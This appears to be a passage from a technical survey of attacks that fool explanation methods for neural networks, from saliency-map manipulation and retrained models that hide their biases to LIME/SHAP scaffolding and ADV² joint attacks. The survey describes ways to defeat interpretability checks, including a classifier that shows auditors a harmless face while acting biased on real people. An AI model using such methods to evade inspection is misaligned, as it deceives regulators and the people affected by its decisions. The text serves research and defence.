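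Random noise alone, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. The top-k and mass-center attacks reduced this overlap much further. However, the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so a low overlap doesn't always mean that a viewer would see a different explanation. Shifts in the center of mass matched the visible change best, and the mass-center attack produced the most striking maps.

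The same weakness affects explanations that point to training examples. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. In a test with photographs of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after a change within the same budget.

### Driving the map towards a chosen target

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map copy an arbitrary picture. In their opening example, the map of an ordinary photograph spells out that someone has manipulated the explanation. Their loss is

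$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert I(x^*) - I^{t} \rVert^2 + \gamma \, \lVert g(x^*) - g(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $x^*$ is the altered image, $I^t$ is the target map and $g$ is the network's vector of outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second penalises any change in the outputs, which is stricter than requiring the same class to win, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two.

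Gradient descent on this loss runs into a problem with ReLU, the unit $\max(0, z)$ found in most image networks. A small example shows why. Take the score

$$S(x) = x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2),$$

which is simply the larger of the two features. At (1.01, 1.00) the score is 1.01 and the gradient map is (1, 0). If the attacker swaps the two values, the score is still 1.01 but the map is (0, 1). A change of 0.01 to each feature has completely reversed the explanation.

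An attacker who follows gradients would not find this change. To improve the map, the attacker needs its derivative with respect to the input, which is the second derivative of the score. The gradient is constant on either side of the kink, so the second derivative there is zero and gives no direction to follow.

The solution is to replace ReLU during the search with a smooth function, softplus:

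$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

With a large $\beta$, the function closely approximates ReLU but has a usable second derivative. In the example with $\beta = 100$, the map at (1.01, 1.00) is (0.73, 0.27) and varies smoothly as the features change, so the attacker can now track how it changes across the kink. After the search, the attacker gives the altered image to the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same substitution.

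Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image network, using 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs for each method. They altered one photograph in each pair over 500 to 1,500 steps to make its explanation map match the other's. The new maps closely resembled their targets. The predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

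Completeness does not prevent this attack. In the two-feature example, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both change from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). The attacker moves the attribution from one feature to the other, and the total stays the same because the score does. A joint attacker has less freedom because the total of a complete map must change with the score.

### Why curvature makes maps fragile

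Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility by the number of pixels. A small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. For a single smooth unit, $S = q(w^\top x)$, the change $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ alters every entry of the gradient by the same relative amount,

$$\varepsilon \, \lVert w \rVert_1 \, \frac{q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)} .$$

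If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equal in size, $\lVert w \rVert_1 = \sqrt{d}$. The effect on a 224 × 224 colour image is then about seven times the effect on a 32 × 32 one. This fits the reported finding that maps were more robust for CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet images.

The single unit is too simple to explain a successful attack, though. Its gradient always points along $w$, so $\delta$ rescales the whole map and leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. This $\delta$ also changes the score most effectively. The map can change independently of the prediction only in a network with several units. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a two-layer network that the most effective direction for changing the map can differ from the most effective direction for changing the prediction.

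A geometric account by Dombrowski and colleagues covers this case. The inputs for which the network's output for the winning class has the same value $c$ form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An explanation-only attacker moves along this surface, and the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends. In the two-feature example, the surface for $c = 1.01$ is an L-shaped line. The attacker goes round its corner, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

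Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. On a circle of radius 1, a walk of length 0.01 turns the perpendicular direction by about 0.6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.01, the same walk turns it by 57 degrees. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at point $p$, scaled to length 1. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, within a small region where the gradient does not come too close to zero,

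$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C \, d(p, p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the region, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The distance along a bent surface can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images may still have very different maps. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound becomes useless, which matches the sharp corners of a ReLU network.

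Dombrowski and colleagues also use the bound to motivate a remedy they call β-smoothing. The classifier keeps its ReLU units for predictions, but the interpreter computes the map from a copy with softplus units and a small $\beta$, typically around 1. In the two-feature example with $\beta = 1$, swapping the values changes the map only from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025).

In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ restored the original maps of manipulated images. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested attacks directly on the smoothed map. These attacks matched their target maps much less closely than attacks on unsmoothed maps did, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so. Averaging the map over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, gave about the same protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

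The smoothed map is more stable, but it explains a function slightly different from the classifier. In the example, the softplus copy gives the input a score of about 1.70, while the classifier gives it 1.01. The bound applies only to movement along a surface of constant output, so it doesn't cover an attacker who also changes the prediction. Other researchers train the network itself to produce stable maps.

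### Changing the model instead of the input

The attacks described so far alter one image and leave the network unchanged. Someone who controls the model can mislead users about every input at once by changing the network instead of the inputs.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained existing ImageNet networks with a second term in the training loss. The usual term keeps the classifications accurate, and the new one trains the network to produce misleading explanation maps. In one version, the maps always highlight the border of the image. Another version swaps the maps for two classes, African elephant and fire truck.

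When Heo and colleagues retrained three networks to mislead Grad-CAM, the border version succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 test images, by a success threshold they set themselves. Swapping the two classes worked well on VGG19 and for Grad-CAM on ResNet50, but almost never on DenseNet121. Across all versions, the networks' accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

Retraining could have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new map might be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this on one retrained network by altering pixels in order of importance and measuring how much the prediction weakened. Following the original map's ranking weakened the prediction almost equally in the old and new networks, while following the new map's ranking weakened it less than altering pixels in random order. The retrained network still relied on much the same pixels, so the new map was wrong.

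Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, needed no access to the interpreter's internals. The synthetic inputs that LIME and SHAP send to the classifier often look unlike real data. An owner with a biased classifier $f$ can therefore build

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\psi$ is a harmless classifier that ignores race and gender. A separate model, trained to tell real records from synthetic ones, decides which to use. Real people get the biased decision, while the interpreter mostly sees the harmless one.

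Slack and colleagues used data on criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime in US communities, and German loan applicants to build classifiers that decided only by race or gender. The table shows how often the attack moved the top-ranked feature away from race or gender when $\psi$ used a single feature, and how often the disguised classifier agreed with the original on real records.

| Data | LIME: attack succeeded | LIME: same decisions | SHAP: attack succeeded | SHAP: same decisions |
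|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise worked nearly perfectly against LIME. Against SHAP, the classifier changed up to a quarter of its decisions on real records. When $\psi$ used two features instead of one, race lost first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67% of the COMPAS records and 71% of the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's completeness, which tends to spread the credit over several features. The attack also depends on recognising synthetic records reliably, especially against LIME. *SHLIME* (2025) seeks a way to counter these attacks and uses the same set-up, in which a regulator can only query the classifier.

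### Attacks with less access, and on newer models

The attacks on images by Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues need the network's gradients, which the owner of a commercial system would rarely share. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) introduced AttaXAI, an attack that needs only the class scores and explanation map for each image submitted. Its loss is nearly the same as the one Dombrowski and colleagues used.

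AttaXAI estimates the direction of improvement by trial and error. The attacker creates $m$ noisy variants $z_k$ of the current image $x$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, submits them all, and calculates the loss $\mathcal{L}(z_k)$ for each. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\nabla} = \frac{1}{m\,\sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\,(z_k - x).$$

This vector tends to point towards variants with a high loss, so the attacker moves the image the opposite way. The method only compares losses at different points, so it needs no second derivatives and also avoids the problem with ReLU.

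Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per image and tested 100 pairs of images in each setting. Every image kept its label. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the new map and its target was $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$. If each map's scores add up to 1, as in the measurements by Dombrowski and colleagues, an average pixel scores about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the error corresponds to a typical deviation of $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$. The match would then be far from exact, even if the brightest regions agree. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also found that a smaller error doesn't always make the map more convincing. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the map error fell by only a quarter to a third, while the change to the image more than tripled in three of the four settings.

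Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, reduced the attack to a single step. The attacker needs the classifier's predictions, its maps and a pool of other images:

1. Find the class that the classifier ranks second for the original image, and pick the pool image that it most confidently assigns to that class.
2. Use the pool image's map to find its most important values.
3. Blend those values faintly into the original image at the same positions.

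For example, the attacker might blend the most important parts of a cat photograph into a photograph of a dog. This changes the explanation map but doesn't move it towards a chosen target.

Pesce and colleagues measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total, so two maps of equal size can differ by up to 200%. A 3% blend of the top fifth of the important values changed a vision transformer's DeepLIFT SHAP maps by 89%, against 41% for random noise. The transformer's confidence in the original class changed by an average of 1.4 percentage points. On ResNet-18, an older type of network, the same attack changed the map by 49% and noise changed it by 42%. When the attacker blended in only the top 1%, noise changed ResNet-18's map slightly more than the attack did. Much of the effect on ResNet-18 therefore comes from the network's general sensitivity rather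 than from the choice of pixels.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can label a photograph by comparing it with a list of phrases, and its map shows how closely each patch matches a phrase. Their attack, X-Shift, makes selected patches resemble an unrelated phrase and uses a separate loss term to keep the label the same. In one example, the label stays "bench" while the attack optimises the map towards "ground". Babadi and Karimipour write in the introduction that X-Shift needs no access to the model's parameters, but the algorithm uses gradients, so in practice the attacker needs a model with public weights.

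On ImageNet, the overlap (IoU) between the most important patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55. On Flickr30k it was 0.73 to 0.87, so the attack moved those maps much less. No label's probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but a change that small doesn't prove that the label held. In a separate comparison, ordinary attacks that flipped the label changed the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. X-Shift kept the label in both cases of that comparison, with a change of 0.0003. The ordinary attacks moved the maps further than X-Shift did, but they had 32 times the perturbation budget.

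| Attack on the input | Access needed | Change in the map | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Gradients | Far larger than from random noise | Same class, little change in confidence |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Gradients | Closely resembles a chosen target | Same class, median output change about 0.001 |
| AttaXAI | Scores and maps, 50,000 queries | Moves towards a chosen target | Same class, scores almost unchanged |
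| EXIAA, with DeepLIFT SHAP | Predictions, maps and other images | 12% to 189%, depending on settings | Confidence changes by 0.3 to 17 points on average |
| X-Shift | Gradients | IoU 0.45 to 0.87 | Largest average probability change 0.004 |

The measures of map change differ too much to rank the attacks by strength. The access column shows that since 2022, attackers have not needed gradients if the system returns a map with each prediction.

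### Correct predictions with misleading reasons

These attacks also work on medical images. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, small perturbations have shifted maps towards a chosen explanation while the model's predictions stayed the same. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* studied this weakness on a larger scale, using 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. It covered locally trained models and a commercial vendor's research prototype, and included a reader study of 270 pairs of X-rays with two radiologists.

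A wrong map does harm only when a doctor acts on it. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, a model correctly labels a scan as malignant but the map highlights the wrong area. A doctor may then take the biopsy there and miss the tumor, or look for the same misleading sign in other patients. Babadi and Karimipour describe a doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis of pneumonia because the map looks absurd. Both are scenarios, not measured effects on doctors' decisions. Accuracy checks would miss either attack because the diagnosis is correct.

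A regulator faces a similar problem with a manipulated model. Heo and colleagues describe a developer whose income predictor relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place and retrains the model so that its explanation maps no longer show it. The regulator can confirm that the predictions are accurate, but without the original model or the training data, it has no unmanipulated map for comparison.

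The interpreter may be working correctly in all the attacks on inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map of an altered image accurately describes the network's sensitivity at that image. The mistake is to assume that the map also holds for the nearly identical image the user thinks they are looking at.

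## How the first joint attack works, 2018

In 2017 and 2018, many researchers expected that a person or a program could detect an adversarial example by checking its attribution map, because ordinary attacks usually disturb the map. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, reported that their interpreter, MASK, produced abnormal-looking masks for adversarial images, and that a classifier trained on the masks told adversarial images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, argued that features people can see, such as eyes and noses, explain a network's answer for a normal photograph of a face but hardly explain its answer for an adversarial one.

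The attacks in these experiments targeted only the classifier. The results therefore showed that an attacker who ignores the explanation tends to change it in detectable ways, but they did not show that every attacker must do so.

Zhang and colleagues tested the belief by attacking the classifier and the interpreter together. In the first version of their paper, from December 2018, they called the attack ACID and covered three interpreters: CAM, the mask network RTS, and MASK. They described gradient-based maps as fundamentally robust against such attacks. By June 2019, they had renamed the attack ADV² and added a variant that works against gradient maps.

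### Three goals and one loss

The attacker starts from an image $x$, picks a target class $t$ and a target map $I^t$, and looks for an altered image $x^*$ that meets three goals:

- The classifier assigns $x^*$ to class $t$.
- The interpreter produces the map $I^t$ for $x^*$.
- The difference between $x^*$ and $x$ is too small to notice.

To hide the attack, the attacker uses the map of the original image as $I^t$. The two maps then explain different classes. For MASK, Zhang and colleagues state that the original map explains the original class, while the altered image's map explains class $t$, because the classifier now predicts $t$.

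The first two goals are hard to impose as strict conditions, since the prediction and the map both depend on the pixels in a highly nonlinear way. Zhang and colleagues therefore turn them into penalties and add them up:

$$\min_{x^*} \; \underbrace{-\log P_t(x^*)}_{\text{prediction loss}} + \lambda \, \underbrace{\lVert I(x^*) - I^t \rVert_2^2}_{\text{map loss}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

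The prediction loss is 4.6 when the classifier gives the target class a probability of 1%, and falls toward zero as the probability approaches 100%. The map loss is the squared distance between the current map and the target map. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the map loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the usual perturbation budget.

PGD can minimise this sum in the same way as an ordinary prediction loss. In the main experiments, the budget was 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 255, and each step moved a pixel by one level.

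The formula also allows other alterations, and in a second variant Zhang and colleagues shifted pixels slightly sideways instead of changing their brightness. They replaced the strict budget with a third penalty, which grows when neighbouring pixels move by different amounts, because that would visibly distort the image.

### What happens when λ is too small or too large

With $\lambda = 0$, the map loss disappears and the method is an ordinary adversarial attack. If $\lambda$ is very small, the prediction changes, but so does the map. A very large $\lambda$ prevents the prediction from changing. When the target is the original image's own map, that image already has a map loss of zero, so the search stays close to it.

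PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the effect of $\lambda$ can be worked out for each pixel separately. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the derivatives of the prediction loss and the map loss with respect to pixel $i$. If they have the same sign, the pixel moves the same way for any $\lambda$. If they have opposite signs, the pixel moves in the direction that lowers the map loss when $\lambda |q_i| > |p_i|$, and otherwise in the direction that lowers the prediction loss.

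A small example shows one such step. Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, and the score of class A exceeds that of class B by

$$S(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 - 1.75 .$$

At the original input (0.50, 0.50), class A leads by 0.25, so the classifier predicts A. A separate interpreter gives the map $(4x_1, x_2)$, which is (2.00, 0.50) for this input. The attacker wants to change the prediction to B while keeping the map the same, using a step size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.10.

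At the start, the map matches its target exactly, so the map loss has a gradient of zero. The first step therefore only lowers the prediction loss, and moves the input to (0.45, 0.45). The lead of A falls to 0.05 and the map changes to (1.80, 0.45). At this point the gradients are

$$p = (0.51,\; 1.54), \qquad q = (-1.6,\; -0.1).$$

The two losses now conflict at both features, because reducing the features lowers the prediction loss while increasing them restores the map. The second step therefore depends on $\lambda$.

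| λ | Combined gradient $p + \lambda q$ | Input after the step | Lead of A | Prediction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.35, 1.53) | (0.40, 0.40) | −0.15 | B | (1.60, 0.40) |
| 1 | (−1.09, 1.44) | (0.50, 0.40) | −0.05 | B | (2.00, 0.40) |
| 20 | (−31.5, −0.46) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.25 | A | (2.00, 0.50) |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, both features keep falling, and the attacker gets the desired class, B, but with a visibly different explanation map. With $\lambda = 20$, the input returns to its starting point after two steps and repeats them forever, and the prediction never changes. Of these three values, only $\lambda = 1$ gives the attacker both class B and a map close to the original.

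The attack can succeed because the classifier depends mostly on the second feature, while the map depends mostly on the first. The attacker can therefore change the prediction by altering the second feature and leaving the first alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch, which they call the prediction-interpretation gap, makes real systems vulnerable.

Changing the prediction while keeping the explanation similar may be harder with real images. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, a later paper on joint attacks that use one alteration for many images, points out that the changes that affect the prediction most tend to fall on the most informative parts of an image, which an interpreter also highlights.

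A value of $\lambda$ that works for one interpreter can be useless for another. Zhang and colleagues used 0.007 for gradient maps and 0.204 for CAM on ImageNet photographs, but 0.02 for CAM on images of skin lesions. These numbers can't be compared to tell how much the attacker cares about the map, because the map loss sums squared differences and so depends on the map's scale and size.

Boopathy and colleagues later automated the choice of $\lambda$. Their $\lambda$ multiplies the prediction loss instead of the map loss, so a smaller value puts more emphasis on the map. They use bisection to find the smallest $\lambda$ at which the attack still changes the prediction. This avoids mistaking the effect of a badly chosen weight for robustness in the interpreter.

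*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* also weights the prediction loss, so a larger weight puts more emphasis on the new class and less on the map.

### Gradient maps need a smooth substitute

To lower the map loss for a gradient map, the attacker needs second derivatives. ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, which is also a problem for explanation-only attacks.

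Zhang and colleagues describe these second derivatives as all zero. That is true of the class scores, wherever they have a derivative. But their map uses the gradient of the class probability, which is computed with a softmax. The softmax is curved, so some of the probability's second derivatives are nonzero. From these, the attacker can learn only how to rescale and mix the existing score gradients. The attacker can't learn which ReLU units are about to switch on or off, which is what changes the score gradients themselves.

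The derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. During backpropagation, Zhang and colleagues replace this step with

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z / \sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & \text{if } z < 0, \\ z / \sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & \text{if } z \ge 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant such as 0.0001. At $z = -0.1$ the function gives 0.005, and at $z = 0.1$ it gives 0.995, so it stays close to the true derivative. But it always has some slope, and the slope is steepest near zero. The attacker therefore gets the strongest signal from units that are close to switching. (The approximation breaks down within about 0.01 of zero, where the formula rises to 1, drops to 0 and rises again.)

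Softplus, which Dombrowski and colleagues used for explanation-only attacks, serves the same purpose. With $\beta = 1$, its derivative is the sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Zhang and colleagues also tried the sigmoid and found that $h$ worked significantly better, probably because the sigmoid poorly approximates ReLU's derivative near zero. At $z = 0.1$, the sigmoid is 0.52, while the true derivative is 1. A softplus with a larger $\beta$ would have a derivative closer to 1 there.

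The search can also fail when the classifier becomes overconfident and its probability for the target class reaches 1. The prediction loss is then flat, and Zhang and colleagues found that its zero gradient kept the attack from reaching inputs with the desired map. The map also fades as the probability approaches 1. With two classes, the gradient of the probability contains the factor $P_t(1 - P_t)$, which falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.001 at 0.999.

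Their remedy is label smoothing, which asks for a high probability but not for certainty. The attacker draws a desired probability $y_t$ at random between $1 - \rho$ and 1, divides the remainder equally among the other classes, and uses the loss

$$-\sum_c y_c \log P_c(x^*).$$

If $y_t$ is 0.97 and the classifier already gives the target class a score of 0.999, the gradient now pushes that score down slightly, which moves the search away from the flat region. During the attack, $\rho$ falls from 0.05 to 0.01, so the attack gradually requires more confidence.

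### CAM works directly, but a mask network needs another loss

The optimisation is simpler for CAM. Zhang and colleagues treat the part of the classifier up to the last convolutional layer, followed by CAM's fixed weighted sum, as one network that takes an image and outputs a map. The attacker needs only the first derivatives of this network, which ordinary backpropagation computes, so PGD can minimise the combined loss without any change to it.

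An attacker can change a Grad-CAM map through the feature maps, which respond to the pixels. The Grad-CAM weights provide no useful signal because they are gradients, and their derivatives are again zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Zhang and colleagues found that the signal through the feature maps was enough.

RTS also computes its map in a single forward pass, but the plain method often failed on it. An encoder, here a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, extracts features from the image at several scales, and a masking model turns those features into the map. Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder strongly influences the map, and that the masking model's output alone gives the attack too little guidance.

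They therefore added a third loss for the encoder:

$$-\log P_t(x^*) + \lambda_1 \lVert I(x^*) - I^t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 \, \ell_{\text{enc}}(x^*).$$

The definition of $\ell_{\text{enc}}$ changed between versions. In December 2018, it penalised differences between the encoder's predictions for the altered and original images, which preserves the original class. By June 2019, it penalised the difference between the encoder's output for the altered image and its output for the target class, which replaces the original class with the target. The later choice makes sense if the interpreter is explaining class $t$, because a mask network can hardly mark out an object that its encoder does not find in the image.

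The attacker must therefore mislead two image networks with the same small change. The change must make the classifier predict $t$ and make the encoder produce features that lead to the desired map.

### MASK has to solve an optimisation problem for each map

Fong and Vedaldi used 300 optimisation steps to compute the MASK map of one image. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) also says that each such explanation takes hundreds of forward and backward passes.

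An attack on MASK is therefore an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let $\ell_{\text{map}}(m; x)$ be the loss that MASK minimises to find a mask $m$ for the image $x$. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{x^*} \; -\log P_t(x^*) + \lambda \lVert m^*(x^*) - I^t \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{where} \quad m^*(x^*) = \arg\min_m \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x^*).$$

Every change to the image changes the inner problem and therefore its solution. Solving the inner problem again at each step of a 1,000-step attack would take 300,000 mask steps at Fong and Vedaldi's setting of 300 per solution. The attacker would still need to know how the finished mask depends on the pixels.

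Zhang and colleagues instead keep a running estimate of the mask and alternate between two updates:

1. Improve the mask estimate $m$ with gradient descent on $\ell_{\text{map}}$, holding the image fixed.
2. Predict where the mask would move next, and update the image so that this predicted mask comes closer to the target and the classifier moves towards class $t$.

For the second update, the predicted mask is

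$$m' = m - \xi \, \nabla_m \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x^*),$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the imagined step. This look-ahead is essential. The current estimate $m$ is just an array of numbers, so its distance from the target does not depend on the image, and the map loss has a gradient of zero. The predicted mask does depend on the image, because the image appears in $\ell_{\text{map}}$.

For a one-pixel illustration, let $\ell_{\text{map}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m - x)^2$, so the finished mask always equals $x$. Suppose $x$ and $m$ are both 0.6 and the target is 0.3. The map loss with the current mask is $(0.6 - 0.3)^2 = 0.09$, whatever happens to $x$, so the attacker learns nothing from it. With $\xi = 0.5$, the predicted mask is

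$$m' = m - 0.5(m - x) = 0.5m + 0.5x .$$

Its value is still 0.6, but it now falls when $x$ falls. The derivative of the map loss is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, so the attacker lowers $x$. The exact derivative, calculated from the finished mask, would be 0.6. One step of look-ahead gives the right direction but half the size. Four steps, the number Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, would give 0.5625. They also found that looking several steps ahead made the attack converge faster.

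They justify the method with the implicit function theorem, which describes how the solution of an equation changes when its inputs change. If the inner problem has a unique solution nearby and is smooth enough, then

$$\nabla_x \, \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert m^*(x) - I^t \rVert_2^2 = -\nabla_{xm} \ell_{\text{map}} \, \big( \nabla_m^2 \ell_{\text{map}} \big)^{-1} \big( m^*(x) - I^t \big).$$

The middle factor is the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. Even for the coarse 28 × 28 mask that Fong and Vedaldi use, the matrix has more than 600,000 entries. The look-ahead step approximates the effect of the inverse without computing it. Zhang and colleagues concede that MASK's loss is not strictly smooth for ReLU networks, so the argument makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

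A running estimate can also drift from the mask that the real interpreter would produce, so the attacker may match the estimate to the target while the user sees a different mask. To correct this, the attack runs MASK in full on the current image every 50 iterations and replaces the estimate with the result. Over 1,000 iterations, it makes about 20 full runs, which take about 6,000 mask steps at Fong and Vedaldi's setting, plus a few mask steps for each ordinary iteration.

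Unlike in the other versions, the image update also handles the two conflicting goals in separate steps. The attack first changes the image to lower the prediction loss, then changes it again to lower the map loss. A binary search finds the largest second step that keeps the classifier's confidence in class $t$ above a set threshold. This threshold largely serves the purpose that $\lambda$ serves in the other versions, since it lets the attacker improve the map as far as possible without losing the new prediction.

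(Readers who compare the papers will find that Zhang and colleagues describe a mask value of 1 as a removed pixel, while Fong and Vedaldi use it for a kept one. The penalty $\lVert 1 - m \rVert_1$ only makes sense with Fong and Vedaldi's definition, since otherwise it would reward removing the whole image.)

### Starting with an ordinary attack

Zhang and colleagues found that minimising the combined loss from the beginning was often inefficient. They instead ran a fixed number of ordinary attack steps first, for example 400, and then added the map loss. They call this a warm start.

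Their explanation is that the ordinary attack quickly brings the image close to the set of adversarial inputs, and the search for one with the right map can start there. The shape of the losses supports this. If the original map is the target, the map loss is lowest at the original image, so it tends to pull the search back towards the original class from the first step. After a warm start, the classifier already predicts $t$ with high confidence, so the prediction loss is nearly flat. The map loss can then determine the direction in which most pixels change, until the confidence begins to drop.

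Each of the 400 steps changes a pixel by one brightness level, and the budget is about eight levels, so a pixel can reach the edge of its budget in about eight steps. The remaining steps can still rearrange the changes within the budget and raise the classifier's confidence.

A warm start doesn't make up for a badly chosen $\lambda$. In the two-feature example, ordinary steps bring the input to (0.40, 0.40), where the classifier predicts B. If the attacker then switches to the combined loss with $\lambda = 20$, two steps take the input back to (0.50, 0.50) and class A.

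*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) builds a similar change of focus into the loss itself:

$$\max\{\ell_{\text{classifier}}, \delta\} + \lambda \, \ell_{\text{interpreter}} .$$

This attack works on both goals from the start. Once the classifier loss falls below the threshold $\delta$, the first term becomes constant and has zero gradient, so training concentrates on the interpreter. The term becomes active again if the loss rises back above $\delta$. The general form of ADV² has no such threshold and relies on $\lambda$ to keep the new prediction.

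### What the attacker has to know

ADV² assumes white-box access to both the classifier and the interpreter. The attacker changes how derivatives pass through the classifier's ReLU units when the target is a gradient map. Attacking CAM requires access to the last convolutional layer and the weights that follow it. Attacking RTS also requires the parameters of the encoder and the masking model, and attacking MASK also requires the exact loss that the interpreter minimises.

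Zhang and colleagues call this assumption realistic. They argue that an attacker who can only query a classifier can train a substitute on its outputs, and that the substitute would also provide a substitute interpreter, since many interpreters derive their maps directly from the classifier. They left this for later work. The argument is stronger for gradient maps and CAM than for RTS, whose mask network has its own parameters, which an attacker can't get by copying the classifier.

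## What the early joint attacks achieved, 2018 to 2022

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, which label about 77% and 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. For each classifier, they drew 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly and randomly picked a wrong target class for each photograph. They attacked four interpreters, one at a time: the gradient map, CAM, MASK and the mask network RTS. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD, which doesn't try to control the interpreter's map. They describe a limit of 1,000 iterations for both attacks, but their list of settings gives between 800 and 1,200 for ADV², depending on the interpreter.

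PGD reached the target class every time. ADV² did too against three of the interpreters, and against MASK it succeeded on 98% of the photographs with ResNet and 96% with DenseNet. The classifiers' average confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.98. Controlling the explanation map as well therefore barely reduced the attacker's success in changing the prediction.

The maps also stayed much closer to the originals. The table gives the average L1 distance per pixel between the maps before and after each attack.

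| Interpreter | ResNet: PGD | ResNet: ADV² | DenseNet: PGD | DenseNet: ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

On ResNet, the IoU with the original MASK map was 0.65 after the joint attack and 0.21 after PGD. For RTS, it was 0.93 and 0.29. Zhang and colleagues tested Grad-CAM separately and found results similar to those for CAM, with an L1 distance of 0.07 after the joint attack and 0.22 after PGD.

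The attacks preserved RTS maps best, even though they involve two networks. This is probably because the mask network no longer uses the classifier after training. To keep the original map, the attacker needs a change that misleads the classifier but has little effect on the mask network's output.

### Why gradient maps resisted most

ADV² had its lowest IoU scores and its smallest advantage over PGD on gradient maps, although by L1 distance alone, MASK maps ended up further from the originals than gradient maps did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on gradient maps to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. The attack relies heavily on the gradient to change the prediction, and the gradient is also the map, so it is hard to change the prediction without disturbing the map. They support this idea with a proof about integrated gradients, which they extend to other gradient-based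 interpreters.

That argument is weak for the plain gradient, which lacks completeness and, in a linear classifier, stays the same even when the prediction changes. A better explanation seems to be that gradient maps in deep networks are fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues found that even random noise replaces most of the highest-ranked pixels. If almost any change to an image disrupts the fine detail of its gradient map, a joint attacker has a lot of detail to restore. The attacker also has more values to match, since the gradient map of a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 entries, while the CAM grid in these two networks has 49 cells.

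On this reading, the resistance doesn't help a defender much, because harmless noise would also disturb the map. The ranking of the interpreters also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues shifted pixels sideways instead of changing their brightness, MASK was more resistant than the other three.

### A test on skin lesions

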